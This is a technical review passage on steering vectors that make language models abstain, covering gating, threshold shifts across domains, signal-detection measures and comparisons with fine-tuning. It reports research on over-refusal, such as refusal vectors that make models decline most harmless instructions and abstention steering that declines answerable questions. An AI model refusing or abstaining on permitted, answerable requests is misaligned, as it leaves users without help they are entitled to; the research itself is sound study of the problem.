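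The December 2025 version of the paper also doesn't specify how the comparison applied the vector. To create training targets for CASAL, Yang and colleagues use the known and unknown labels to push unknown questions towards abstention and known questions away from it. If they did the same for plain steering, the test used information that a deployed system wouldn't have, and the lost accuracy can't be due to pushing known questions towards abstention. If they added one vector to every question, some loss is unsurprising. At a strength of 4, the vector would move an average known question past the average unknown one by three times the gap between them, so the model would probably treat it as unknown. The drop in accuracy is more consistent with adding one vector to every question, but it doesn't rule out the use of labels.

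The 10% figure is also a poor guide to how plain steering would perform in use, because it comes from steering at layer 30. Hallucination fell most with steering between layers 10 and 20, so anyone who had run the sweep would choose a layer in that range. A fair comparison with another method would use the best layer and strength for each method, chosen on validation questions.

### Why a setting that works on trivia can fail elsewhere

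Suppose we run a sweep on trivia and pick a push of 2, the middle of the range that separates James from Brown. In a new domain, the model's ignorance numbers may start from different values, even if they are still higher for unknown questions than for known ones. The values below are invented.

| Domain | Known question starts at | Unknown question starts at | Pushes that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
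| Trivia | 1 | 3 | above 1, up to 3 |
| Medicine | 2.5 | 3.5 | above 0.5, up to 1.5 |
| Multiple choice | 0 | 1.5 | above 2.5, up to 4 |

With a push of 2, the model declines both medical questions and answers both multiple-choice questions. The vector points in the right direction in all three domains, but no single strength works for all of them. An evaluation that reported only the abstention rate would show no transfer to multiple choice and, misleadingly, perfect transfer to medicine.

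The best setting also depends on what share of users' questions the model can answer. Suppose a given strength prevents half of the hallucinations on unknown questions but loses a fifth of the correct answers on known ones, and that without steering the model gets every known question right and every unknown one wrong. On a validation set with 100 questions of each kind, steering prevents 50 hallucinations and loses 20 correct answers. If users ask 190 known questions and 10 unknown ones, it prevents 5 and loses 38. The vector has the same effect on each kind of question in both cases, but few people would choose this strength in the second. Validation sets with equal numbers of known and unknown questions are convenient for building a vector, but they can favor a strength that is too high for ordinary use.

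### How reliably vectors steer at all

Most evidence on how the effects of steering vectors vary across inputs comes from behaviors other than abstention. Tan and colleagues used questions with two answer options and measured how far steering shifted the model's preference towards the option that expressed the target behavior. The shift varied widely between questions. In several datasets, steering moved the model's preference away from that option on almost half of the questions.

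Part of the variation came from which letter, A or B, labeled the option that expressed the behavior. Tan and colleagues had randomized the letters, so the vector shouldn't have been biased towards either one. Steering still worked better towards one letter than the other, and the favored letter differed between datasets. An abstention vector's success on a multiple-choice test may likewise depend on which letter labels the "I don't know" option.

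They also tested the vectors on changed prompts, which included instructions to show more or less of the target behavior. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts tended to stay easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen (1 would mean exactly the same order), but the effects were weaker on average. Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for abstention, because steering is most needed in domains where a model guesses much more than it did on the questions used to build the vector.

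Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause of unreliable steering using 36 datasets of the same kind and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and on 3% to 50% of them depending on the dataset. They then built vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. These vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no prompt type clearly steered better than the others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and attributes reliability mainly to how the model represents the behavior in a given dataset.

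Two measurements predicted which datasets would be easy to steer: how closely the individual differences between positive and negative examples agreed with their average, which is the steering vector, and how cleanly the two groups separated along that vector. Both take little compute, so one could apply them to abstention before using a vector in a new domain. If known and unknown medical questions overlap heavily along a vector built on trivia, no fixed strength will make the model decline one group and answer the other. Even clean separation doesn't guarantee that steering will work, since models can represent that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway.

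Braun and colleagues also found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely with the choice of examples, while those built from 200 to 500 were almost identical. When the contrast set is small, part of the difference between two vectors, or between two domains, may be sampling noise.

How much steering depends on the model is less clear. Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be easy to steer in both of their models, even though the models differ in size and training. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (*Steering off Course*, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families and found that many didn't improve and some got worse. Their results don't contradict Tan and colleagues, because they studied three other techniques for changing a model's computation, not difference-in-means vectors. But they are a reason to doubt steering results from only one or two models,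 which include most of the results on abstention.

None of these three papers tested abstention vectors. Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues also measured preferences between two options instead of reading full replies. The wrong-way rate of one third is therefore not an estimate for "I don't know" vectors, which in some models turn nearly all replies into refusals. But it does show why an average effect is not enough evidence that steering works on the questions that matter.

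### Reading the activations before the reply

The best layer and strength also depend on where the vector's activations come from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method the same and varied only the text and token positions they took activations from. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on targets that included mentioning a given concept, adopting a style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. A reply counted as a success only if it showed the target behavior and was still readable.

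Steering vectors worked best when built from activations at the last token of a prompt that asked for the behavior, with an average success rate of 0.476. Averaging activations over all tokens of that prompt gave 0.333. Using activations from replies that showed the behavior, without the prompt, gave about 0.2. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector captures what the model is about to do more than what the text already contains.

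This finding supports the usual practice of reading abstention activations at the end of the question. But when a model hallucinates on an unknown question, it is about to guess at that point rather than abstain. A vector that contrasts known with unknown questions may therefore capture the model's ignorance but not its decision to abstain. A contrast based on the model's behavior, like the one Du and Hu tried, would fit the finding better.

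Ye and colleagues report the best result from a sweep over the source layer, the steering layer and the strength, and they warn that settings fixed in advance might do worse. As a check, they repeatedly split the questions at random, chose all three settings on one part and tested them on the other. Vectors taken from the last token of the prompt still did better than vectors taken from replies. The check guards against settings that fit particular questions by chance, but it does not test a change of domain, because both parts came from the same tasks.

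### Gates

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a simple gate for safety refusals. It uses one vector for recognizing a type of prompt, called the condition vector, and another for causing refusal. It works as follows:

1. Build the condition vector c from a contrast set, here 4,050 harmful prompts and as many everyday instructions. Lee and colleagues average the activations over all tokens of each prompt and take the main direction of difference.
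2. When a new prompt arrives, take the model's activation x at a chosen layer.
3. Project x onto c, which means keeping only the part of x that lies along c.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between x and this part, which is higher the more of x lies along c. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also squash the projection with a nonlinear function.)
5. Compare the similarity with a threshold θ. If it is on the chosen side, add the refusal vector while the model writes its reply. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

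In the notation used so far,

x′ = x + g · m · r

where g is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. The system checks the prompt only once, so an open gate stays open for the whole reply.

The gate requires a layer for the check, a similarity threshold, and a choice of whether similarity above or below that threshold opens it. Lee and colleagues choose these settings by trying many combinations on the training prompts and keeping the one that best balances missed harmful prompts against needless refusals. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the gate uses layer 7 and opens when the similarity is below 0.048.

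Adding the refusal vector to every prompt made seven models refuse between 46% and 99% of harmless instructions. With the gate, they refused 2% to 7%. Most models also refused fewer harmful prompts with the gate than without it. Hermes 2 Pro, for example, refused 19% of harmful prompts before any steering, 98% with steering but no gate, and 83% with the gate.

Harmful requests are probably easier to tell from everyday instructions than questions a model can answer are from those it can't, because harmful requests have distinctive subjects and words. The test prompts also came from the same two sources as the training prompts. The results therefore show that a gate can prevent most of a fixed vector's unwanted effects on other prompts when it detects its target prompts accurately. They don't show that a gate for detecting questions the model can't answer would do the same on new subjects.

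A gate can also apply steering at partial strength. *GAPS* (2026) describes a general form in which g takes any value from 0 to 1, and mentions a method that sets g with a probe. *Dr. No* (2026) applies a graded gate to abstention in models that answer questions about images. At the last token of the input, it averages the activations of a few sparse-autoencoder latents associated with abstention. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, then converts this average to a value of g between 0 and 1. An optional floor keeps g above zero, so every question gets at least a little steering, even when the latents give no sign that the model should abstain.

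Suppose a graded gate reads the ignorance number u from the earlier example and sets

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−3(u − 2)))

which is one half at u = 2. For James, u is 1 and g is about 0.05. For Brown, u is 3 and g is about 0.95. A full push of 4, which without a gate made the model decline both questions, now moves James only from 1 to 1.2 but moves Brown from 3 to 6.8. The model declines the Brown question and answers the James question. Unlike a fixed push, the gate widens the distance between the two, so the exact strength matters less.

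### How a gate fails in a new domain

Gating shifts much of the problem of generalizing to new domains from the vector to the gate. If a gate perfectly identified the questions a model can't answer, the system could print "I don't know" whenever the gate opened, without any steering. Even a good vector has no effect when the gate wrongly stays closed.

The cutoff may be wrong for the new domain. In the invented medical domain, the known question starts at 2.5, so the gate above opens to 0.82 and the push of 4 moves the question to 5.8. The model then declines a question it could have answered. The unknown multiple-choice question starts at 1.5, so the gate opens only to 0.18 and the model guesses. The fixed push caused the same two failures. Lee and colleagues found that working thresholds vary a great deal between models, from 0 to 0.1 for various conditions in Hermes 2 Pro and from 0.4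 to 0.6 for harmfulness in Zephyr. They say that thresholds depend more on the model than on the condition. They didn't test how far a threshold shifts when the condition stays the same and the subject changes, which is what happens in a new domain.

Like a steering vector, a condition vector can pick up topic. A gate that used the contaminated vector from the earlier two-number example could steer the model away from answering questions about LeBron James and let it invent facts about a made-up city.

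Even an uncontaminated gate may not respond to a new reason for not knowing, such as the false premise in the Wimbledon question. It may also miss cases of the kind it was built to detect. For example, a gate that used only Ferrando and colleagues' latent for unknown names would leave Gemma 2 2B unsteered on nearly half of the new song titles, regardless of steering strength.

Prompt format also matters. Lee and colleagues note that averaging over all tokens may introduce length biases. A one-line trivia question and a question that follows a page of medical notes could therefore get different scores even if the model is equally unlikely to answer either one correctly. A gate that uses only the last token avoids the averaging but is sensitive to how the prompt ends.

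Lee and colleagues did test unseen categories in one experiment, which shows how a gate can appear to transfer. They reversed the comparison so that the model would answer only one type of prompt and refuse everything else. The restriction also held for categories absent from the training data, such as gambling and financial advice. It worked better when the permitted category was very different from the others, as hate speech was, than when it was more similar to them, as legal opinions were.

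This is good generalization if the goal is to restrict a model to one subject, but the same design could be harmful for abstention. A gate that recognizes trivia questions the model can answer, and steers on everything else, might open on nearly all medical questions because they don't look like trivia. The model would then abstain on most of the medical questions it can't answer, but also on so many that it can answer that it would be of little use in medicine.

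Researchers can check a gate without generating replies by counting how often it opens on known and unknown questions from the new domain. If it opens more often on unknown questions, but too often or too rarely overall, a new threshold may be enough. If it opens equally often on both at every threshold, it needs a different condition vector. The check requires labeled questions from the new domain, and once the gate has been adjusted on those labels, its results no longer show whether the original settings transfer.

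## Why methods must be compared at the same answer rate

In the two-number example, a stronger push made the model decline more questions, but the gap between the LeBron James question and the Wilson Brown question stayed the same. If real models behave like this, steering changes how often a model abstains without making it better at choosing which questions to decline. Comparing two methods at different abstention rates may then show only which one makes the model abstain more often.

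### A constant push moves the threshold

Suppose a model gives each question a score and abstains whenever the score is above zero. The score is

s = w · x + b

where x is the activation on the question, w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. (In the two-number example, w is (1, 0) and b is −4.) Steering adds the vector r, multiplied by the strength m, so the score becomes

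w · (x + m r) + b = s + m (w · r)

The added term is the same for every question, so all scores rise by the same amount and the order of the questions stays the same. Changing b would have had the same effect.

In this simple model, no fixed vector can improve the order. A better contrast set only aligns the vector more closely with w, so a lower strength is enough.

Suppose the scores of known and unknown questions follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and steering adds 1.5 to the scores. Suppose also that every score is 1 higher in a new domain, perhaps because the wording is less familiar.

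| | Average score, known | Average score, unknown | Over-abstention rate | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original domain, unsteered | −2.25 | −0.75 | 1% | 23% |
| Original domain, steered | −0.75 | +0.75 | 23% | 77% |
| New domain, steered | +0.25 | +1.75 | 60% | 96% |

The two averages are 1.5 apart in every row, so the model separates known from unknown questions equally well throughout. The vector only seems to work better in the new domain when judged by the abstention rate alone. If its strength were lowered so that steering added only 0.5, the rates in the new domain would return to 23% and 77%.

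Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, has a standard way to measure separation and threshold apart from each other. In terms of abstention,

d′ = z(abstention rate) − z(over-abstention rate)

c = −½ [z(abstention rate) + z(over-abstention rate)]

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 77% becomes about 0.75 and 23% about −0.75). The sensitivity d′ measures separation, and it is 1.5 in all three rows of the table. The criterion c measures the threshold, and it falls from 1.5 to 0 and then to −1 as the model becomes readier to abstain. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies these formulas to safety refusals, with the result that its title gives.

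In the invented example from the first section, the stronger vector raised the model's abstention rate from 60% to 90% and its over-abstention rate from 10% to 55%. Its d′ fell from about 1.5 to about 1.2, so the stronger vector made the model worse at telling the questions apart. Real scores may not follow bell curves of equal width, so small differences in d′ don't mean much.

### Where real networks differ

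Many current transformers rescale the activation to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward block, as *Angular Steering* (2025) points out. The effect of adding a steering vector then depends on how far it turns the activation, and it turns short activations further than long ones. A vector of length 50 at right angles to an activation turns it by 27 degrees if the activation has length 100, but by only 14 degrees if it has length 200. If known questions had longer activations than unknown ones, steering would affect them less, which could improve the separation between the two, while shorter activations could make it worse.

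*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) measured how much this rescaling can affect performance. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained to improve reasoning worked less well at layers 23 and 24 than at neighboring layers. Inserting the layer-24 vector just after the next layer's rescaling step, instead of before it, largely restored performance.

Attention and the later layers also react to the push. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* writes the steered model's scores for the possible next tokens as

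y = N(x + m r + R) W

where N is the rescaling, W converts the result into token scores, and R collects everything that the later parts of the network do differently because of the push. R can vary between questions, so it could change their order. But the paper proves that R stays bounded as m grows, while m r does not. At very large strengths the output therefore depends only on the vector and not on the prompt. Every question then gets the same score, and d′ is zero.

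The same vector also affects some questions more than others, as Tan and colleagues found for other behaviors. Suppose the push in the worked example varied at random between questions, with a standard deviation of 1. The scores would spread out more, and the steered model would abstain on 30% of known and 70% of unknown questions in the original domain, compared with 23% and 77% for a constant push. Uneven effects improve the separation only if they are larger on questions the model can't answer, which is the purpose of a gate.

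### How steering affects the threshold in practice

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) derives the constant shift from the assumption that models represent concepts as directions. The paper tests this with yes-or-no questions about whether a model would say things that fit a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Its formula adds an amount proportional to the steering strength to the log-odds of a persona-matching answer (the logarithm of the ratio of that answer's probability to the other answer's). The formula's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it had a correlation of 0.98 with the behavior of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

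The formula holds only within a limited range of steering strengths. Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to averages over many questions, which could hide large differences between individual questions. The fit therefore supports the threshold account of steering for average behavior, but doesn't show that steering leaves the order of questions unchanged.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity and criterion separately for a model's decision to act or hold back, which is similar to abstention. On When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls an external tool only when it should, they steered five models towards acting. Mistral-Small-24B's rate of tool calls rose from 37% to 55%, but its accuracy fell by 3 points. In four of the five models, steering increased correct calls but reduced correct decisions not to call.

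Dong and colleagues considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so this experiment could not have found a large change in sensitivity. Their results on other benchmarks are more informative. Steering towards acting lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on cases that call for action and cases that don't) in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When they chose the sign and strength of steering using 50 labeled examples from each benchmark, steering lowered balanced accuracy in only one combination. On benchmarks where the model replies with a set answer word, adding a constant to that word's score did as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations.

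Adding a constant only shifts the threshold, so it is a useful baseline for abstention too. *Dr. No* includes such a baseline, which raises the score of an "Unanswerable" option by a fixed amount. If a steering vector can't outperform this baseline, we have no reason to think the vector helps the model choose which questions to decline.

Training on correct labels, by contrast, raised sensitivity. In the four models that Dong and colleagues trained, it increased accuracy by 17 to 24 points on held-out questions of the same kind. The gain didn't carry over to other benchmarks, where some models improved and others got worse, and the changes were no larger than after training on shuffled labels. This shows that fine-tuning can improve separation on questions like those in the training set without improving it elsewhere, although these models weren't trained to abstain.

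Steering can also reduce sensitivity while a benchmark score rises. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) uses a fear direction to steer a model that rates hazards in images. Steering moved the criterion by 1.5 towards reporting danger and lowered d′ from 1.52 to 1.03, but the macro-F1 score, which averages performance over the possible ratings, rose by 0.174. The unsteered model rarely gave the highest rating, "Red", although 37 of the 65 test cases called for it, so giving that rating more often raised the score even though the model had become worse at telling the cases apart. The test set is small, but a test set of mostly unanswerable questions could inflate an abstention vector's score in the same way.

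### Coverage, risk and matched coverage

Measuring sensitivity requires labels showing which questions a model knows the answer to. Coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the error rate among answered questions) are more common measures and require only the correct answer to each question. A model that always abstains has zero coverage, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that the model's risk is undefined.

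*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) describes the usual setup, in which a system gives each answer a confidence score and withholds answers below a threshold. Each threshold gives one coverage and one risk, and together these points form the risk-coverage curve. Lowering the threshold increases coverage and usually risk. One system is better than another if it has lower risk at the same coverage. Researchers can trace a similar curve for a steered model by varying the steering strength, but a fine-tuned model has only one point unless something else adjusts its coverage.

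In the worked example, suppose there are 100 known and 100 unknown questions, and the model gets every known question it answers right and every unknown one wrong. In the original domain, the steered model answers 77 known and 23 unknown questions, for a coverage of 50% and a risk of 23%. In the new domain it answers 40 and 4, for a coverage of 22% and a risk of 9%. Raising the steering strength in the original domain until coverage fell to 22% would also give a risk of 9%, so the lower risk doesn't show that the method separates the questions better in the new domain. A method that did separate them better, with averages 2 apart instead of 1.5, would reduce the risk at 50% coverage from 23% to 16%.

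To compare steering with fine-tuning at matched coverage in a new domain, an evaluator can first measure the fine-tuned model's coverage, which is the share of questions it answers. The evaluator then adjusts the steering strength until the steered model answers the same share of the same questions, and compares the two models' error rates. Choosing the strength this way only requires counting abstentions, so it doesn't require correct answers from the new domain.

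Comparing methods at the same answer rate doesn't show whether a method would work well without adjustment, so a full test of transfer would also include results with the original settings.

Another option is to put a price on errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses a score equal to

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − τ)

where τ is the chance of being right below which no answer is better than an answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, describe a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. At τ = 0.5 the second has the higher utility, at 0.32 compared with about 0.02. At τ = 0.95 the first is slightly above zero and the second is at −0.04. Utility can therefore tell users which model suits them, but not which one is better at abstaining. The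 second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only its most confident 5%.

### Better answers or better abstentions

Zhang and colleagues (not the group that introduced R-Tuning) used matched coverage to find out what models learn from abstention training. They compared this training with selective answering, in which the model always produces an answer and a separate confidence estimator decides whether to withhold it.

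At a fixed coverage, a method can lower risk by giving better answers or by withholding more of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues write the risk r at coverage k as

r = r₀/k − A − ((1 − k)/k) D

where r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. A is the answering ability, meaning the number of answers the method corrected minus the number it broke, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the distinguishing ability, which is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the starting model got wrong.

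Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a method makes it abstain on 30 questions, 24 of which it would have got wrong. D is then 80%, and 16 of the 70 remaining answers are wrong, so the risk is 23%. If training also corrects 7 of those 16 answers without making any right answers wrong, A is 10% and the risk falls to 13%, even though the abstentions are no better than before.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar with TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and scores abstentions separately. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions (questions people typed into a search engine), PopQA and TriviaQA. TruthRL's distinguishing ability averaged 84.29% across the nine model-dataset pairs.

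They then applied three confidence estimators to the untrained models at the same coverage. The average log-probability of the answer gave a distinguishing ability of 59.47%, and asking the model whether its answer was true gave 74.84%. The third, semantic entropy, samples ten more answers, groups them by meaning and treats disagreement as a sign of doubt. It reached 84.64%, essentially the same as TruthRL. The paper's figures imply that abstaining at random would have given about 55%. TruthRL still had lower risk than selective answering because its answering ability averaged 5.07%, while selective answering doesn't change the answers.

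This suggested training a model only to answer correctly and letting a confidence estimator decide when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues call this approach TAPS. They compared it with R-Tuning and with two reinforcement-learning methods, TruthRL and UCPO. The confidence estimator in the figures below is a probe trained to predict whether an answer is right.

| Coverage matched to | Risk of that method | Risk of untrained model with probe | Risk of TAPS with probe |
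|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL (average of three reward settings) | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

TAPS had 8.1 points less risk than R-Tuning, 1.5 points less than TruthRL and 9.4 points less than UCPO. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons with TruthRL, but its average lead is fragile because it comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5.05 points. On the other two models, TAPS was 0.30 points worse on average. R-Tuning and UCPO both had higher average risk than an untrained model with a probe. A study that compared steering only with R-Tuning could therefore conclude that steering is better even though a simple confidence threshold would have beaten both.

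None of these tests was out-of-domain. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. They fitted the probes on the same training questions, and a probe fitted on trivia could fail on medical questions for the same reasons as a gate. They also didn't test steering. Their results don't show which technique transfers better, but the split of risk would help answer that question. In Yang and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison, for example, it would show whether the lost correct answers became abstentions or errors.

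### The answer rate of a trained model is hard to change

Zhang and colleagues tried to vary TruthRL's coverage by retraining it with different rewards for abstention. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, while the reward for abstaining was set at −0.5, 0 or 0.5. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the three versions' coverage differed by less than 5 percentage points. For instance, all three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered between 72.7% and 73.9% of the TriviaQA questions.

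In a wider sweep of abstention rewards on the same model, coverage stayed near 100% at a reward of −1, which penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer. Coverage dropped sharply at −0.9, and raising the reward further changed it little or inconsistently.

A confidence estimator added after abstention training can only lower the answer rate further, because the model has produced no answers to the questions it declined. If the model declines too often in a new domain, an operator could reduce a steering vector's strength, but would probably have to retrain a fine-tuned model.

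*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why the answer rate gets stuck. If p is the probability that a model answers, the training signal for changing p is proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.001. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model contains the same factor, so it also becomes too weak to pull the model back. If answering everything would lose points on average, training can push the model towards abstaining even on questions it could answer, and then leave it there.

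Che and colleagues demonstrated this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less on 500 held-out easy questions. When forced to answer them, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The collapse didn't occur when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the answer rate also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

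The explanation fits a collapse to almost no answers better than it fits TruthRL, which answered between 19% and 92% of questions in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Che and colleagues say that TruthRL's training data may not meet the condition that answering every question loses points. Their remedy is still similar to TAPS, in that the model answers every question during training and learns to report its confidence, and the operator applies a threshold only when the model is in use.

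## Whether steered abstention transfers to new datasets and formats

When a paper reports that an abstention direction generalizes to new data, it can mean any of three things:

- Detection: in the new data, activations on unanswerable questions lie further along the direction than activations on answerable ones.
- Control: adding the direction makes the model abstain more often on the new data.
- Selectivity: the steered model declines the questions it should decline and still answers the others.

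Models sometimes answer questions that can be identified as unanswerable from their activations, so detecting these questions doesn't guarantee control over whether a model abstains. A vector that controls abstention may still not be selective, since a strong one can make a model decline everything. Users need a model that declines only the questions it should, and a test of this has to include answerable questions. The published evidence is strongest for detection and weakest for selectivity.

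### Reading a direction on new passages

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) tested detection of unanswerable questions about a given passage. The model should answer only from the passage, so a question is unanswerable if the passage lacks the answer, even if the model learned it in training. For example, "When was the player LeBron James born?" would be unanswerable if the passage covered only one of his seasons.

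They used four datasets. SQuAD 2.0 has Wikipedia passages with unanswerable questions that look plausible, and RepLiQA has documents that don't appear on the web. In this version of Natural Questions, each question comes with a Wikipedia paragraph. MuSiQue asks questions that require facts from several paragraphs. For each dataset, Lavi and colleagues found a direction as follows:

1. Compute a difference-in-means vector between unanswerable and answerable questions at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens between the user's prompt and the reply. This gives many candidate directions.
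2. Add each candidate to the model's activations on separate validation questions, and record p, the probability that the reply begins with "un". This is the first token of "unanswerable", which the prompt tells the model to reply when the passage lacks the answer.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest average of log(p / (1 − p)).
4. To classify a new question, project its activation onto the chosen direction and compare the result with a threshold set on the validation questions.

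The score in step 3 averages over answerable and unanswerable questions, so a candidate direction gains as much from making the model decline an answerable question as an unanswerable one. The procedure therefore selects directions that control whether the model abstains, even if they don't limit abstention to unanswerable questions. The chosen directions can still be used to detect unanswerable questions because every candidate is a difference between the two groups.

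On the dataset used to find the direction, this method did slightly worse than a logistic-regression classifier trained on the model's activations. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the direction had a macro-averaged F1 score of 83.7%, compared with 86.5% for the classifier. In Gemma-3-12B, the scores were 82.4% for the direction and 87.8% for the classifier. On three of the four datasets not used to build either method, the direction did better by an average of 8.14%. On the fourth, MuSiQue, the classifier did better by 8.4% to 12.2%.

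The classifier comes from earlier work that used the model's last layer, whereas the chosen directions come from layers near the middle. Part of the directions' advantage may therefore come from the choice of layer rather than the simpler method.

The threshold transferred less well than the direction. These are some of the results for Llama, with "flagged" meaning classified as unanswerable:

| Built on | Tested on | Flagged with original threshold: unanswerable / answerable | Flagged with new threshold: unanswerable / answerable |
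|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | RepLiQA | 91% / 7% | 92% / 9% |
| SQuAD | MuSiQue | 98% / 84% | 77% / 23% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD | 19% / under 1% | 78% / 13% |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 96% / 72% | 96% / 71% |

The SQuAD direction flags almost every question in MuSiQue, answerable or not. It therefore catches a larger share of the unanswerable questions there than in RepLiQA, but this doesn't show that it transfers better. With a threshold chosen on labeled MuSiQue questions, the same direction separates answerable from unanswerable questions reasonably well. This is an example, in real data, of the threshold shift described in the previous section.

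Lavi and colleagues conclude that, with new thresholds, the directions work about equally well whichever dataset they come from. The last row of the table doesn't fit this conclusion. Recalibration may have gone wrong there, since the new threshold for the Natural Questions direction hardly changed its results on SQuAD and RepLiQA either. In Gemma, the Natural Questions direction worked on MuSiQue after recalibration, flagging 74% of unanswerable and 26% of answerable questions.

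The direction's average lead over the classifier on the three datasets grew from 8.14% to 9.73% with new thresholds. But only the direction got new thresholds, and setting them requires labels from each new dataset, so 8.14% is the fairer comparison. Before recalibration, the direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 7 of 12 dataset pairs in each model.

Some of the remaining errors come from wrong labels rather than from the direction. Lavi and colleagues checked 100 misclassified questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions by hand and found that 26 had wrong labels. They attributed 53 of the errors to the direction.

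They also tested the directions on two datasets with other reasons for abstaining. SelfAware includes questions that are subjective, philosophical or without a scientific consensus. CREPE has questions from online forums that rest on false premises, like the one about the year LeBron James won Wimbledon. On SelfAware, the F1 scores were 71% to 79% with new thresholds and 46% to 57% with the original ones. On CREPE, they were 59% to 62% with new thresholds and 36% to 46% with the original ones.

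Random guessing on a balanced test would score about 50%, so the directions detect false premises only slightly better than chance. The SelfAware result is better, but its two groups of questions differ in style, which may again explain part of the result. Lavi and colleagues didn't steer the model on either dataset, so both results concern only detection.

### High control with almost no selectivity

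When Lavi and colleagues steered the models on the passage questions at the highest strength they tried, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones, averaged across datasets. Using the formula from the previous section, these averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.2. On their own datasets, the directions did about as well as a detector that flags 84% of unanswerable and 16% of answerable questions, which has a d′ of about 2.

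Subtracting the direction at the same strength lowered abstention to 19.4% on unanswerable questions and 2.0% on answerable ones, a d′ of about 1.2. The models therefore still distinguished the two groups somewhat when steered towards answering, but hardly at all when steered towards abstaining. Milder steering probably does better than either extreme.

The 96.8% result is good evidence that steering can control abstention, but not that this control transfers to new datasets. Lavi and colleagues steered each model on validation questions from the same dataset that supplied the direction, and they report no test of steering on a different dataset. Their evidence of transfer to new datasets concerns only detection.

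### Steering tests without answerable questions

*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few tests of control on a new dataset. It comes from a different group from those behind R-Tuning and TAPS. It uses two datasets of ambiguous questions, each paired with a clear counterpart. In AmbigQA, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" leaves out the sport. In SituatedQA, "Who was the president in 1989?" leaves out the country.

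They found that one to three of the thousands of numbers in an activation carry most of the information about ambiguity, and that both datasets share the same ones. A classifier using only those numbers was 89% to 97% accurate. Some of that accuracy could come from wording, since the clear versions contain extra details such as a place or a year.

Each steering vector was built from 100 ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained and 100 clear ones. It was then tested on 500 ambiguous questions that the model had originally answered, so abstention without steering was 0%. A vector from AmbigQA that changed only three numbers in Llama 3.1 8B made the model abstain on about 50% of the SituatedQA questions. A vector from SituatedQA itself achieved 50.4%, so switching datasets made almost no difference. Steering was much weaker in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which abstained on 24% and 12%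 of SituatedQA questions even when the vector came from that dataset.

This supports control on a new dataset, though the two datasets are similar, since both consist of short English questions that lack a detail. It doesn't support selectivity, because Zhang and colleagues steered only ambiguous questions. They argue that gating the steering with an ambiguity classifier would protect clear questions, and they tested their classifiers on TriviaQA, where most questions are unambiguous. The classifiers flagged 2% to 11% of the questions, depending on the model and the training data. A gate with those error rates would limit how many clear questions are steered, but this is again a test of detection, because they didn't measure how many clear questions the gated system would decline.

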